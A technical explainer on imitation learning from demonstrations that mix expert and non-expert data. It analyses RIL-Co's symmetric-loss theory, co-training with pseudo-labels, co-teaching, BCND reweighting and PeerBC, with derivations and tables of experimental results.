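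(1 − α)ℓ(g) + (1 − b)ℓ(−g) = (α − b)ℓ(−g) + (1 − α)c.

Averaging each line over its group, adding the results and halving the sum gives the lemma. A share b of expert pairs occurs under both labels. Because the loss is symmetric, the two copies together contribute ℓ(g) + ℓ(−g) = c, whatever score the classifier gives them. The same happens to a share 1 − α of the non-expert pairs. The contamination therefore multiplies the clean risk by α − b and adds a constant. As long as α − b is positive, the classifier that minimises the contaminated risk also minimises the clean one.

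Theorem 1 draws the consequence for the policy. Once the best classifier g* is in place, the policy can change the risk only through the average of ℓ(−g*) over its own pairs, so ℓ(−g*) acts as its reward. If this reward averages A_E over expert pairs and A_N over non-expert pairs, the learner receives κA_E + (1 − κ)A_N. By symmetry,

A_E − A_N = c − 2R(g*; ρ_E, ρ_N).

A classifier that scores everything zero has a clean risk of c/2. Any classifier that separates the groups better than that makes the difference positive, and the learner then does best at κ = 1. At that point the learner's density matches the expert's, and because densities and policies correspond one to one, its policy does too.

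### Where the majority comes in

The argument works only if α − κ(1 − λ) is positive. Nobody can observe κ, and it changes as the policy trains. λ must therefore keep the expression positive for every κ up to 1, which requires α > 1 − λ. Tangkaratt and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so the requirement becomes α > 0.5, their version of the expert-dominance assumption.

The one-half threshold on the expert share follows from this choice of λ. With λ = 0.7, the same proof would cover any expert share above 0.3. But the learner's own behaviour would then make up only 30% of the negative class, so the classifier would train on less of the behaviour it has to score. At λ = 1, the policy would drop out of the objective.

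With α = 0.4 and λ still 0.5, the multiplier is 0.4 − 0.5κ, which is negative when κ exceeds 0.8. Minimising the contaminated risk then maximises the clean one, so the classifier gives high scores to non-experts and the reward favours their behaviour. This result comes from applying the lemma to a case that Tangkaratt and colleagues exclude. It implies that the learner should hover around κ = 0.8, twice the expert share of the data, rather than collapse, because the reward favours the expert below 0.8 and the non-expert above it.

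The same calculation puts the resting point at α/(1 − λ), or at 1 if that is smaller.

| Expert share of the data | Learner's expert share, λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 |

The column for λ = 0 is ordinary adversarial imitation, which copies the mixture. In this idealised game, falling just short of a majority does little harm.

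Even with an expert majority, the classifier's task isn't easy. With α = 0.6 and λ = 0.5, the multiplier falls from 0.6 when the learner behaves like a non-expert to 0.1 when it behaves like the expert. The differences in risk between classifiers shrink to a sixth of their size, so detecting them takes roughly 36 times as many samples, and the learner's reward becomes least reliable as it approaches the expert.

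### The result on corrupted labels

The lemma restates a result about classification that has nothing to do with imitation. Charoenphakdee, Lee and Sugiyama (2019), in *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels*, consider two piles of data, each a blend of true positives and true negatives in unknown proportions. If true positives make up a share p of one pile and q of the other, training a classifier to separate the piles with a symmetric loss gives

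corrupted risk = (p − q) × clean risk + c(1 − p + q)/2.

RIL-Co's lemma is this formula with p = α and q = κ(1 − λ). Charoenphakdee and Sugiyama also co-wrote the RIL-Co paper. *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review from the same team as the 2019 paper, traces the idea to 2015, when Menon and others proved it for the zero-one loss, which counts errors, and van Rooyen and others extended it to all symmetric losses. The 2019 paper added a formula for losses that are not symmetric.

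Charoenphakdee and colleagues assume that p is larger than q, and note that the classifier's labels need flipping otherwise. In ordinary classification, a few correctly labelled examples would show whether a flip is needed, but RIL-Co has no such examples.

*On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers from a language model. Swapping the two answers flips the label, so an annotator's different error rates for the two labels average out to a single rate. In one example, 80% of the pairs have one label and no errors, while the other 20% have the other label and an error rate of one half, which is equivalent to an error rate of 10% throughout. As long as the error rates stay below one half, a symmetric loss ranks reward models in the same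 order as clean labels would, so this method also needs most of the labels to be right.

### What goes wrong with a logistic loss

GAIL usually uses the logistic loss, ℓ(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). For this loss, ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) is 1.39 at z = 0 and 3.10 at z = 3, so the bracket in the proof is no longer constant and leaves a penalty on confident scores.

The penalty can outweigh the reduction in clean loss. When p = 0.65 and q = 0.45, and only experts produce a given pair, raising its score from 0 to 3 lowers the clean loss by 0.64, which the multiplier of 0.2 reduces to 0.13. The bracket grows by 1.71, which adds 0.77 after multiplying by 0.45. The total is smallest at a score of log(0.65/0.45), only about 0.37.

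But a small score can still have the right sign. The densities of the two classes differ by

ρ' − [λρ_N + (1 − λ)ρ_π] = (α − b)(ρ_E − ρ_N),

so when α − b is positive, a pair is more common in the positive class exactly when it is more typical of experts. A logistic classifier that can fit every pair separately gives positive scores to those pairs and negative scores to the others. Expert behaviour then earns more on average than non-expert behaviour, and on the line between the two groups the conclusion of Theorem 1 survives without a symmetric loss. (This is a derivation from the lemma's assumptions, not a result in the RIL-Co paper.) It agrees with the finding of Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, that estimating class probabilities is enough to optimise balanced error without knowing how corrupted the labels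 are.

Symmetry therefore matters when the classifier is limited or there is little data. As an extreme case, Long and Servedio proved in 2010 that when labels are flipped at random, minimising any loss from a large convex family, including the logistic loss, can leave a linear classifier no better than random guessing. *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson, 2015) starts from this theorem.

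Charoenphakdee and colleagues measured the effect with small neural networks trained on 500 examples from each pile and tested on clean data. With p = 0.65 and q = 0.45, the classifier is in the same position as RIL-Co's when 65% of the data come from the expert and the learner is 90% expert. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, over 20 runs.

| Dataset | Logistic | Savage | Sigmoid | Unhinged | Barrier hinge |
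|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| spambase | 72.6% | 73.6% | 80.9% | 84.1% | 82.3% |
| waveform | 75.8% | 73.2% | 85.4% | 87.1% | 86.1% |
| twonorm | 80.2% | 75.9% | 95.4% | 96.7% | 96.2% |
| mushroom | 81.3% | 79.5% | 94.4% | 91.1% | 93.4% |

On clean labels, all the losses did about equally well. The savage loss has bounded values, which limit the harm from any one wrong label, but it is not symmetric. It did no better than the logistic loss overall, so bounded values alone don't explain the sigmoid's advantage.

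### Choosing a symmetric loss

The sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^z), is half the mean absolute error and equals one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the label. Its gradient is therefore the logistic gradient multiplied by that probability. RIL-Co's theory thus leads to the same kind of weight as BCND, except that the probability is for the label "demonstration" or "not" rather than for an action.

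It also has the same weakness, in that badly misclassified examples barely change the classifier. The next table gives the slope of each loss for an example on the decision boundary (z = 0) and a confidently misclassified one (z = −5).

| Loss | ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) | Slope at z = 0 | Slope at z = −5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | varies | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Unhinged, 1 − z | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1 | 0.25 | 0.007 |
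| Normalised logistic | 1 | 0.36 | 0.002 |
| Average of the last two | 1 | 0.31 | 0.004 |

The unhinged loss of van Rooyen and colleagues avoids the problem because it is linear. It is convex and symmetric, but it has no lower limit, so a classifier can keep reducing it by inflating its scores. It was the best loss on three of the four datasets with the small networks above, but Charoenphakdee and colleagues found that it mostly failed at balanced accuracy with convolutional networks on images. Their barrier hinge loss is symmetric for scores within a set range and steeply penalises scores outside it. In adversarial imitation the score also determines the reward, so an unbounded loss would mean an unbounded reward.

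RIL-Co uses an active-passive loss, which comes from *Normalized Loss Functions for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020). Dividing any loss by its sum over all labels makes it symmetric. For two classes, the normalised logistic loss is ℓ(z)/[ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z)]. *Active Negative Loss* (2024) explains that a normalised loss tends to underfit on its own. An active-passive loss addresses this by combining an "active" loss, which only raises the probability of the given label, with a "passive" loss, which explicitly lowers the probabilities of the wrong labels. The sigmoid loss can serve as the passive part.

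It is less clear how much this helps with only two classes, because raising one probability always lowers the other by the same amount. In the table, the average of the two losses is steeper than the sigmoid near the boundary and flatter far from it. Using the average may therefore speed up learning on examples near the boundary, but it won't correct a classifier that is confidently wrong.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues prove that minimising a symmetric loss recovers which class is more likely, but not by how much. All these losses share this limitation, which matters more for a reward than for a classifier. In the misaligned-gripper example, realigning makes up 0.9% of all expert steps and 0.8% of all non-expert steps, so it earns the full reward. Grasping at once makes up 0.1% of expert steps and 3.2% of non-expert steps, so it earns the minimum. The classifier therefore favours the correct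 action in a state where own-likelihood weighting favours the mistake. But if experts reached the state in 0.8% of their steps instead of 1%, realigning would fall to 0.72% of expert steps, below the non-expert 0.8%, and both actions would earn the minimum. The learner would then have to find out from later rewards that realigning is better. A logistic classifier's scores would still rank the two actions correctly.

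### Learners that leave the line

The set of possible behaviours is far larger than the line between ρ_E and ρ_N. An untrained policy moves at random and reaches states that neither experts nor non-experts visit. Even a learner that copies the expert at 60% of its steps and a non-expert at the rest is generally not on the line, because a mistake changes which states come next. It would be on the line if it chose which one to copy at the start of each episode and kept to that choice.

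Scores can show whether a learner is off the line. A learner on it, like a perfect clone, earns a weighted average of the two groups' returns, so it can't do worse than the non-expert. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) re-ran RIL-Co and GAIL on an equal mix of data from a fully trained policy and an early version of it. On HalfCheetah, the early policy earned 4,030 and the trained one 15,948. RIL-Co ended at 1,632 and GAIL at 3,036, though GAIL's results varied widely. RIL-Co's learner was therefore well off the line, at least in this implementation and with an expert share right at the edge of its condition. If GAIL had reproduced the mixture, it should have matched the data's average of about 9,989.

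The learner can leave the line without misleading the classifier. If it does something that nobody demonstrated, the only examples of that behaviour are its own pairs, which all count as negative. The reward then pushes the learner back towards the demonstrations, although the theorem does not guarantee that it reaches them.

A subtler difficulty is that the expert's policy may no longer be the only solution. Suppose a task has a single decision, where experts choose A 60% of the time and B 40%, and non-experts always choose C. With α = 0.8, the demonstrations are 48% A, 32% B and 20% C. With λ = 0.5, half of the negative class is C and the other half is the learner's own choices. If the learner chooses A less than 96% of the time and B less than 64%, both actions are more common in the demonstrations than in the negative class, so both earn the full reward under a sigmoid loss. Every split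 between A and B within those limits, including the expert's 60/40, therefore maximises the objective.

With α = 0.5, only the expert's split would work, so a larger expert majority constrains the policy less. In this example the policy never gains by choosing C, and if A and B are equally good routes, the extra freedom is harmless. It is more harmful if B is a pause that the expert makes only when necessary. Pan and colleagues face a similar problem with their score-based reward, because a policy can do well by concentrating on a few high-scoring pairs. They prove that it recovers the expert only under an extra condition that limits such concentration.

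### Samples that nobody has

The theorem's negative class contains samples from ρ_N, which an unlabelled dataset does not provide separately. Supplying them would require first sorting out a set of bad demonstrations, which means labelling the quality of that part of the data. This explains how the classifier could get the misaligned gripper right even though the mistake is the more common action there, because it compares the demonstrations with known non-expert behaviour and does not depend on how often each action occurs.

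RIL-Co fills the gap with demonstrations that its own classifiers label as non-expert, so the guarantee is only as good as those labels. The lemma also shows how much error it can absorb. Suppose a share e of the supposed non-expert samples is really ordinary expert behaviour. The multiplier becomes α − λe − (1 − λ)κ, and with λ = 0.5 the learner comes to rest at

κ = 2α − e,

or at 0 or 1 if this falls outside that range. This is again a calculation, and it treats the errors as a random draw from the expert's behaviour.

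With α = 0.6, the learner still recovers the expert if up to 20% of the samples are wrong. If the samples are drawn at random from the whole dataset, the wrong fraction e is 0.6 and the learner copies the mixture, as it would without them. If they all come from the expert, the learned behavior is only 20% expert, although the expert supplied most of the demonstrations. A larger expert majority allows more errors, up to 60% wrong samples at α = 0.8, but the labels must still separate expert from non-expert in the right direction, and the symmetric loss cannot determine that direction.

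## Several learners that check one another

The simplest way for RIL-Co to get non-expert samples is pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on its own guesses. The classifier scores the demonstrated pairs and adds those that score below zero to its negative class. Tangkaratt and colleagues warn that this can make the classifier overconfident in its mistakes.

The weights in the classifier's objective show how strong this effect can be. Demonstrations have a weight of ½ as positives, pseudo-labelled pairs have ¼ as negatives, and the learner's own behaviour has the remaining ¼. RIL-Co takes at most the lowest-scoring fifth of a batch as pseudo-labelled pairs, so a pair that always falls in that fifth is at least five times as frequent among them as in the dataset. Relative to its frequency in the dataset, that pair has a weight of at least 5 × ¼ = 1.25 as a negative and ½ as a positive.

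If a single classifier followed this rule and gave a low score to a good but unusual expert movement, it would weight training against that movement two and a half times as heavily as training for it. This would keep the score low.

### Two classifiers on separate halves

Co-training, an idea that Blum and Mitchell introduced in 1998, has two models select or label data for each other. RIL-Co combines it with pseudo-labelling, as follows:

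1. Split the demonstrations once into two halves, D₁ and D₂, and create a classifier for each, g₁ and g₂.
2. Let the policy act until it has produced 640 new state–action pairs.
3. Draw 640 pairs from D₂, score them with g₂, and take the 128 with the lowest scores below zero. These are the presumed non-expert samples for g₁.
4. Draw 640 pairs from D₁, score them with g₁, and select samples for g₂ in the same way.
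5. Update both classifiers. For g₁, the positives come from D₁, and the negatives are an equal blend of the samples chosen by g₂ and the policy's new pairs.
6. Improve the policy by reinforcement learning with the reward ℓ(−g₁(s,a)), and go back to step 2.

Only g₁ rewards the policy, so g₂ matters only through the samples it picks. Taking the lowest scores is a heuristic for finding the pairs that a classifier is surest about. (The paper's appendix calls them the "least negative" scores, but its explanation, that they lie far from the decision boundary, fits only the most negative ones.)

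The split interrupts the feedback described above. g₁ treats every pair in D₁ as a positive example. If g₁ happens to give one of them a low score, that score affects what g₂ learns but does not directly cause g₁ to lower it further. The error can return to g₁ only if g₂ generalises it to similar pairs in D₂ and then selects those.

### When a wrong start corrects itself

A larger danger is a classifier that gets the two groups the wrong way round, with high scores for non-experts and low scores for experts. Whether RIL-Co can recover from this follows from a small extension of Lemma 1, the result that mixed data multiply the clean risk by a single factor. (The extension and its consequences are derived here and do not appear in the RIL-Co paper.)

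Let κ_P be the expert share among the samples labelled non-expert. The expert share of the whole negative class is then λκ_P + (1 − λ)κ, where κ is again the learner's own expert share and λ the weight on the pseudo-labelled samples. The same proof gives the multiplier

α − λκ_P − (1 − λ)κ.

The previous section treated the share of wrong labels as fixed. In RIL-Co, the share depends on the classifiers, and ranges from 0 if they separate the groups perfectly to 1 if they reverse them. The table gives the multiplier for λ = 0.5.

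| Expert share of the data | Classifiers | Learner all non-expert (κ = 0) | κ = 0.5 | Learner all expert (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Correct | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | Reversed | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.40 |
| 0.4 | Correct | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 | Reversed | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.60 |

A positive multiplier pushes the classifiers towards the correct separation, and a negative multiplier pushes them towards the reverse. With α = 0.6, correct classifiers stay correct throughout training. Reversed classifiers can persist for a while if the learner already behaves partly like an expert, but their reward then favours non-expert behaviour, so the learner gets worse and κ falls. Once κ drops below 2α − 1, which is 0.2 here, the multiplier turns positive and the classifiers switch to the correct separation.

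With α = 0.4, the multiplier for reversed classifiers is negative whatever the learner does. They keep selecting experts as examples of bad behaviour, and the learner ends up copying the non-experts. Even after a correct start, the learner improves only until κ passes 0.8, where the multiplier turns negative. It would hover around that point if the non-expert samples were genuine, but with pseudo-labels the reversed classifiers also select the wrong samples, so the learner doesn't recover.

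This also changes the advice on λ. With real non-expert samples, a larger λ lowers the expert share that the method needs. With pseudo-labels, recovery from a reversed start requires α > λ, while staying correct up to κ = 1 requires α > 1 − λ. Raising λ to 0.7 would raise the first threshold to 0.7 and lower the second to 0.3. The best compromise is λ = 0.5, which Tangkaratt and colleagues chose so that pseudo-labels would not influence the classifiers more than real data do.

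A second classifier doesn't settle which of the two is right, and exchanging samples spreads errors as well as corrections. Suppose g₁ is correct and g₂ is reversed, with α = 0.6 and κ = 0.5. The good samples from g₁ give g₂ a multiplier of 0.35, which pushes it towards the correct separation. The bad samples from g₂ give g₁ a multiplier of −0.15, which pushes it towards the reversed one. The correction is stronger here, so small training steps would probably bring both classifiers to the correct side.

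All of this assumes that mislabelled pairs are a random sample of expert behaviour. In practice they are the expert pairs with the lowest scores, so the damage may fall mainly on movements that experts rarely make.

### RIL-Co's experiments

In experiments published in 2021, Tangkaratt and colleagues used four locomotion tasks in the PyBullet simulator. For each task they trained a policy by reinforcement learning and saved six snapshots from different stages of training. The best snapshot was the expert. The table gives the snapshots' total rewards.

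| Task | Expert | The other five snapshots |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,500 | 1,300; 1,000; 700; −1,100; −1,000 |
| Hopper | 2,300 | 1,100; 1,000; 900; 600; 0 |
| Walker2d | 2,700 | 800; 600; 700; 100; 0 |
| Ant | 3,500 | 1,400; 1,000; 700; 400; 0 |

Every dataset had 10,000 expert pairs, plus up to 7,500 pairs drawn at random from the other snapshots. The researchers label the noise rates 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, but the actual rates are 0, 9%, 20%, 33% and 43%. Expert pairs therefore made up at least 57% of every dataset, so the experiments didn't test datasets without an expert majority.

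The learners trained for 20 million steps, and the results are averages over five runs. RIL-Co did best at the three highest noise rates, while GAIL and plain cloning got worse as noise increased. GAIL with RIL-Co's symmetric loss but without pseudo-labels was less robust than RIL-Co, which agrees with the theory that a symmetric loss is not enough by itself. GAIL with the unbounded unhinged loss did very poorly on Walker2d and Ant even with clean demonstrations.

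On clean data, GAIL tended to do better than RIL-Co. Tangkaratt and colleagues suspect a bias from the pseudo-labels and suggest starting with λ = 0 and raising it gradually to 0.5. The extended multiplier supports this explanation, because when all demonstrations are expert, every pseudo-label is wrong and the multiplier is ½(1 − κ), half of GAIL's 1 − κ. The classifier still favours the expert but has a weaker signal to learn from.

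The ablations removed one component of RIL-Co at a time. One variant replaced the symmetric loss with the logistic loss, and another used a single classifier that labelled its own data. RIL-Co outperformed both. The single classifier trained on the whole dataset, while each of RIL-Co's two classifiers trained on half, so more data cannot explain RIL-Co's advantage.

The mix of data probably made the task easier than the noise rates suggest. The non-expert pairs came from five policies, so even at the highest noise rate each policy supplied only about 9% of the data, compared with the expert's 57%. In the re-run by Pan and colleagues, where RIL-Co did much worse, a single early policy supplied half the data.

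The second feature concerns the start of training, when the classifiers learn to separate demonstrations from the behaviour of an untrained policy and so give low scores to demonstrations that resemble it. In these datasets, such demonstrations were bad, because some came from snapshots with rewards near or below zero. A human beginner who reaches for the can and grasps too early doesn't behave much like a randomly initialised network, so the first pseudo-labels may be less reliable for human demonstrations.

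A final test compared RIL-Co with VILD (Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues, 2019), which assumes Gaussian noise around the expert's actions. VILD had done poorly on the snapshot data even at the lowest nonzero noise rate. This time, the researchers combined 10,000 expert pairs on Ant with 7,500 pairs made by adding Gaussian noise to the expert's actions. VILD did much better on these data, and after 20 million steps RIL-Co reached a similar score without assuming any particular noise distribution. The other methods did worse than both.

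### Exchanging the examples that fit best

Bo Han and others developed co-teaching in 2018 for classifiers trained on data with wrong labels, and Tangkaratt and colleagues adapted it to cloning as a baseline in the VILD paper. Their version trains two policies that each output a single action, and measures their loss by squared error. At each update, each policy selects the examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other policy trains on them.

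For a Gaussian policy with a fixed variance, a small squared error means a high likelihood. Co-teaching is therefore a form of own-likelihood weighting with weights of one or zero, except that each policy's weights come from the other policy. An action that one policy has memorised by accident still has a low likelihood under the other, so it gets a weight of zero in the first policy's training.

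The test data came from ten simulated demonstrators who took an optimal policy's action plus noise, with standard deviations from 0.01 to 1.0. Only three performed well on Ant under Gaussian noise, with total rewards between 3,514 and 3,985. The fourth earned 536, and the rest earned less. But all ten centred their Gaussian noise on the optimal action, and the least noisy demonstrators' distributions had by far the highest peaks. The optimal action was always the mode, which favours selecting by likelihood.

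Plain cloning often learned well at first and then deteriorated, with sharp drops on Ant and Walker2d. The VILD paper's explanation is that neural networks tend to learn simple, consistent patterns first and memorise irregular examples later. Co-teaching did better than plain cloning overall, but worse than VILD. VILD's learner could practise in the environment and the two cloned policies could not, so part of the gap is unrelated to noise.

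Co-teaching also involves choosing how many examples to discard, which normally requires some idea of the noise rate. *USN* (Yu, Han and Tsang, 2024) replaces the second model with an estimate of uncertainty. The actions are discrete, and wrong ones come from two sources. Amateurs who label recorded scenes may choose at random when a scene confuses them, and a predictor trained on a few expert labels may make errors that depend on the state.

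USN first trains on the whole batch in the usual way. It then sorts the examples by loss and uses the model's uncertainty to decide how many of the highest-loss examples to treat as suspect. It uses uncertainty for this because loss and uncertainty tended to rise together as the researchers added noise. For the suspect examples, USN adds negative learning, in which a label marks an action to avoid.

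In tests on simple physics tasks and Atari games, USN brought a significant improvement in up to 94.44% of comparisons. This doesn't mean that the policies reached 94% of expert performance. Adding USN to methods other than plain cloning helped only above a certain noise level.

Yu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for needing more optimal demonstrations than bad ones. But their method, USN, relies on networks learning correct labels before wrong ones, which they expect when most labels within a class are correct. In the misaligned-gripper state, a model that has learned the recorded proportions of the two actions has a loss of 0.94 for realigning and 0.49 for grasping. USN would therefore be more likely to flag realigning, the correct action, as suspect.

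### Averaging policies fitted to separate parts

Averaging BCND's five networks protects against accidental peaks in any one of them, even though the networks never select examples for one another. Suppose one network has overfitted an odd action and gives it a density of 5, while the other four give it 0.1. The average is about 1.1, so a common action that all five networks give a density of 2 gets more weight. The overfitted network alone would have weighted the odd action two and a half times as heavily as the common one.

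The ablation by Sasaki and Yamashina separates the effect of averaging from that of reweighting. The table gives average scores, scaled so that the expert scores 1 and a random policy scores 0.

| | One network | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.196 | 0.438 |
| Weights from the previous policy | 0.366 | 0.747 |

Averaging alone helped more than reweighting alone. Together they raised the score by 0.551, more than the sum of their separate gains, 0.412. We would expect this if averaging also makes the weights more reliable. These results mean that comparing BCND with a single clone exaggerates what the weights contribute, as the re-run by Chen and colleagues also suggests.

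### Mistakes that both halves share

Separate learners are good at removing errors that come from chance. Suppose the experts' correct action appears in 60% of the recorded visits to a state, and a single wrong action appears in the rest. If each half of the dataset has 20 of these visits, the wrong action will be more common in a given half about 13% of the time, but in both halves only about 1.6% of the time, so disagreement between the halves exposes most of these errors.

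When the gripper is misaligned, the correct action makes up only 39% of the recorded visits. If the data is split randomly into halves with 200 such visits each, there is about a 99.8% chance that grasping too early is the more common action in both. Two policies trained on the halves would then agree on the wrong action, and their agreement would look like confirmation. More data would make this agreement more likely. Splitting the data into more parts would not help, because a random split gives every learner the same mixture of actions.

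Splitting the data doesn't help RIL-Co with shared errors either, since two reversed classifiers recover only if the expert share is high enough.

### Penalising agreement that chance would produce

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision*, who are not the group behind PriFT, take a different approach. They treat the noisy demonstrations themselves as a "peer" and penalise a policy for agreeing with them too readily. Their method for cloning, PeerBC, maximises

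average of log π(a_i|s_i) − ξ × average of log π(a_k|s_j).

The first term is plain cloning. The second is a penalty, weighted by ξ, that pairs the state from one randomly drawn example with the action from another. A policy that always takes the most popular action matches the real pairs well, but it matches the shuffled pairs equally well, so at ξ = 1 the penalty cancels the gain.

The paper illustrates this with four states in which the demonstrators chose 1, 1, 1 and 0. A policy that copies them agrees every time, but random pairs would also match with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, so its score is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Wang and colleagues present this reduction as a punishment for memorising the demonstrations, but copying still scores higher than any other set of outputs in the example. Always choosing 1, for instance, scores zero.

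A short calculation shows what the penalty does change. Suppose the score counts matches, as in the example, and the policy can choose freely in each state. Let p(a|s) be an action's share of the demonstrations in state s and p(a) its share of the whole dataset. The best action is then the one with the largest value of

p(a|s) − ξ p(a).

PeerBC therefore favours actions that are more common in a state than in the data as a whole, so it can recover an expert whose action is in the minority. Suppose there are two actions, A and B, each correct in half of the states. Demonstrators choose A 40% of the time where it is correct and 20% of the time where it is wrong, so B is always more common. But A makes up 30% of the whole dataset, so with ξ = 1 it scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 where it is correct, while B scores 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1. Where B is correct, the signs are reversed, so the rule favours the correct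 action in every state.

The paper's Theorem 1 covers this case. It considers two actions with error rates e₊ and e₋ and requires e₊ + e₋ < 1, which here is 0.6 + 0.2. With N demonstrated pairs and a probability of at least 1 − δ, it limits the learned policy's error rate to

[(1 + ξ)/(1 − e₊ − e₋)] √(2 log(2/δ)/N).

The paper allows any ξ of zero or more, which can't be right. At ξ = 0 there is no penalty, so the rule always chooses B and is wrong in half of the states, however much data there is. At ξ = 1, the rule above recovers the expert for every pair of error rates that satisfies the condition.

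This works only because the error rates depend solely on the correct action and not on other features of the state, which is rarely true of people's mistakes. In the misaligned-gripper state, realigning has a share of 0.39 and grasping 0.61. If realigning makes up 5% of all recorded actions and grasping 30%, their scores at ξ = 1 are 0.34 and 0.31, so the correct action scores slightly higher. If grasping makes up only 20%, its score is 0.41 and the mistake scores higher. The result therefore depends on how often people grasp in other states, which is irrelevant to whether they should grasp in this one.

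In experiments on four Atari games, the demonstrators were agents whose training had stopped at about 70% to 90% of full performance. The table gives average game scores over three runs.

| Policy | Pong | Boxing | Enduro | Freeway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 15.1 | 67.5 | 150.1 | 21.9 |
| Plain cloning | 14.7 | 56.2 | 138.9 | 22.0 |
| PeerBC, ξ = 0.2 | 18.8 | 67.2 | 177.9 | 22.5 |
| PeerBC, ξ = 0.5 | 16.6 | 75.6 | 230.9 | 22.4 |
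| PeerBC, ξ = 1 | 16.7 | 69.7 | 230.4 | 8.9 |
| Fully trained agent | 20.9 | 89.3 | 389.6 | 33.3 |

At ξ = 0.5, PeerBC did better than the demonstrator on all four games. Sharpening may explain part of the gain. With the logarithm in the objective, the weight on log π(a|s) is p(a|s) − ξp(a). When this weight is negative, the objective rises without limit as the action's probability falls to zero, so training pushes that action out of the policy. Wang and colleagues also mention a bias towards less random policies as a possible cause. The best ξ varied between games, and a poor choice could seriously hurt performance, as it did on Freeway, so choosing ξ would require some way to measure success.

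They also tried co-training between agents that saw different parts of the state. On Atari, one agent's input lacked the even-numbered coordinates and the other's lacked the odd-numbered ones. Each agent played, the other relabelled the recorded states with the actions it would have taken, and both learned from these labels with the same penalty for blind agreement. In principle, different views help expose mistakes that a random split can't, because something that misleads one agent may be invisible to the other.

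On Breakout, the two agents scored 264 and 269 with this method, compared with 148 and 138 when each trained alone. With CoPiEr, an earlier co-training method, they scored 108 and 83, so exchanging labels made them worse than training alone. Both agents could also detect bad shared habits from the game's true rewards, which learners with only unlabelled demonstrations don't have.

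## When the common behaviour displaces the skilled one

Splitting the data among several learners removes chance mistakes, but not mistakes that many demonstrators share. Whether own-likelihood weighting still recovers the expert's behaviour depends on how much of the data comes from the expert, whether the non-experts all make the same mistake, how much the expert's actions vary, and whether those actions are the most common ones in the states that decide the outcome.

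The percentages illustrating these conditions are calculated, not measured. The calculations use BCND's five rounds and, unless the text mentions a Gaussian, a policy that can represent any distribution. With such a policy, an action's probability in round k is proportional to the kth power of its share of the data.

### The expert's share

When every expert takes one action in a state and every non-expert takes another, BCND lowers an expert share of 45% to 27%, as calculated earlier. The same rule raises an expert share of 55% to 73%. The counts don't indicate which action is the skilled one.

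Reweighting therefore relies on the more common action being the right one. Suppose the demonstrations split 60/40 between two groups, with a 70% chance that the larger group is the expert one. A plain clone would then take the expert's action 54% of the time on average, and BCND 65%. But if the larger group turns out to be the non-experts, BCND takes the expert's action only 12% of the time, compared with 40% for the clone. If either group is equally likely to be the expert one, the two methods do equally well on average, but BCND's results vary more.

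### Whether the mistakes agree

The expert needs to supply more than half of the actions only if all the non-experts make the same mistake. The table shows an expert who supplies 40% of the actions, first when the non-experts are split among three different mistakes and then when they all make the same one.

| Non-expert actions | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
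| Three habits with 20% each | 40% | 57% | 73% | 84% | 91% |
| One habit with 60% | 40% | 31% | 23% | 16% | 12% |

More generally, suppose the expert divides its actions evenly among j options and the non-experts divide theirs among m others. The expert's options are the most common when the expert share in that state exceeds

j / (j + m).

With one good action and one possible mistake, expert demonstrations must make up more than 50% of the data for the good action to be the most common. This threshold falls to 25% with three equally common mistakes and to 10% with nine. It rises to 67% if the expert splits evenly between two good actions while the non-experts all make the same mistake.

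These thresholds apply to a policy that can represent each mistake separately. A single Gaussian averages them, so mistakes that lie close together count almost as one. Suppose the expert's action is +1, again with 40% of the data, and the three mistakes are −0.8, −1.0 and −1.2. The first fit has a mean of −0.2, which is closer to all three mistakes than to the expert's action. The expert's weighted share then falls to 31% in round two and about 2% in round five, whereas a flexible policy would have raised it to 91% by then.

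### A falling expert share on Ant

In *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Wang, Du and Xu (2023), a different group from the PriFT and PeerBC teams, ran the experiment that comes closest to testing these thresholds. They trained an optimal policy by reinforcement learning and created three weaker ones. In one version of the data, the weaker policies were checkpoints saved during training. In the other, they were the optimal policy with Gaussian noise added to its actions, with standard deviations of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.6. The three weaker policies contributed equal amounts of data.

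In the experiments on the locomotion task Ant, the share of optimal data started at 50% and was lowered in steps to about 17%. BCND beat plain cloning by a clear margin at 50%, but its performance dropped as the optimal share fell, and below 25% it did worse than plain cloning. The table adds the share of each weak policy, calculated from the mixing ratios.

| Optimal to non-optimal data | Optimal policy | Each weak policy | BCND compared with plain cloning |
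|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 17% | Clearly better |
| 1 to 3 | 25% | 25% | Loses its advantage below this point |
| 1 to 5 | 17% | 28% | Worse |

The advantage ends where the optimal policy stops being the largest single source of data, which matches the threshold for one good action against three equally common mistakes. The match is suggestive, but it depends on the weak policies acting differently from one another while visiting much the same states as the optimal one. That would be plausible for the checkpoints. With Gaussian noise around the optimal action, that action would remain the mode whatever the optimal policy's share of the data, so the threshold would not apply. The test also covered only one task, and the researchers were comparing BCND with their own method.

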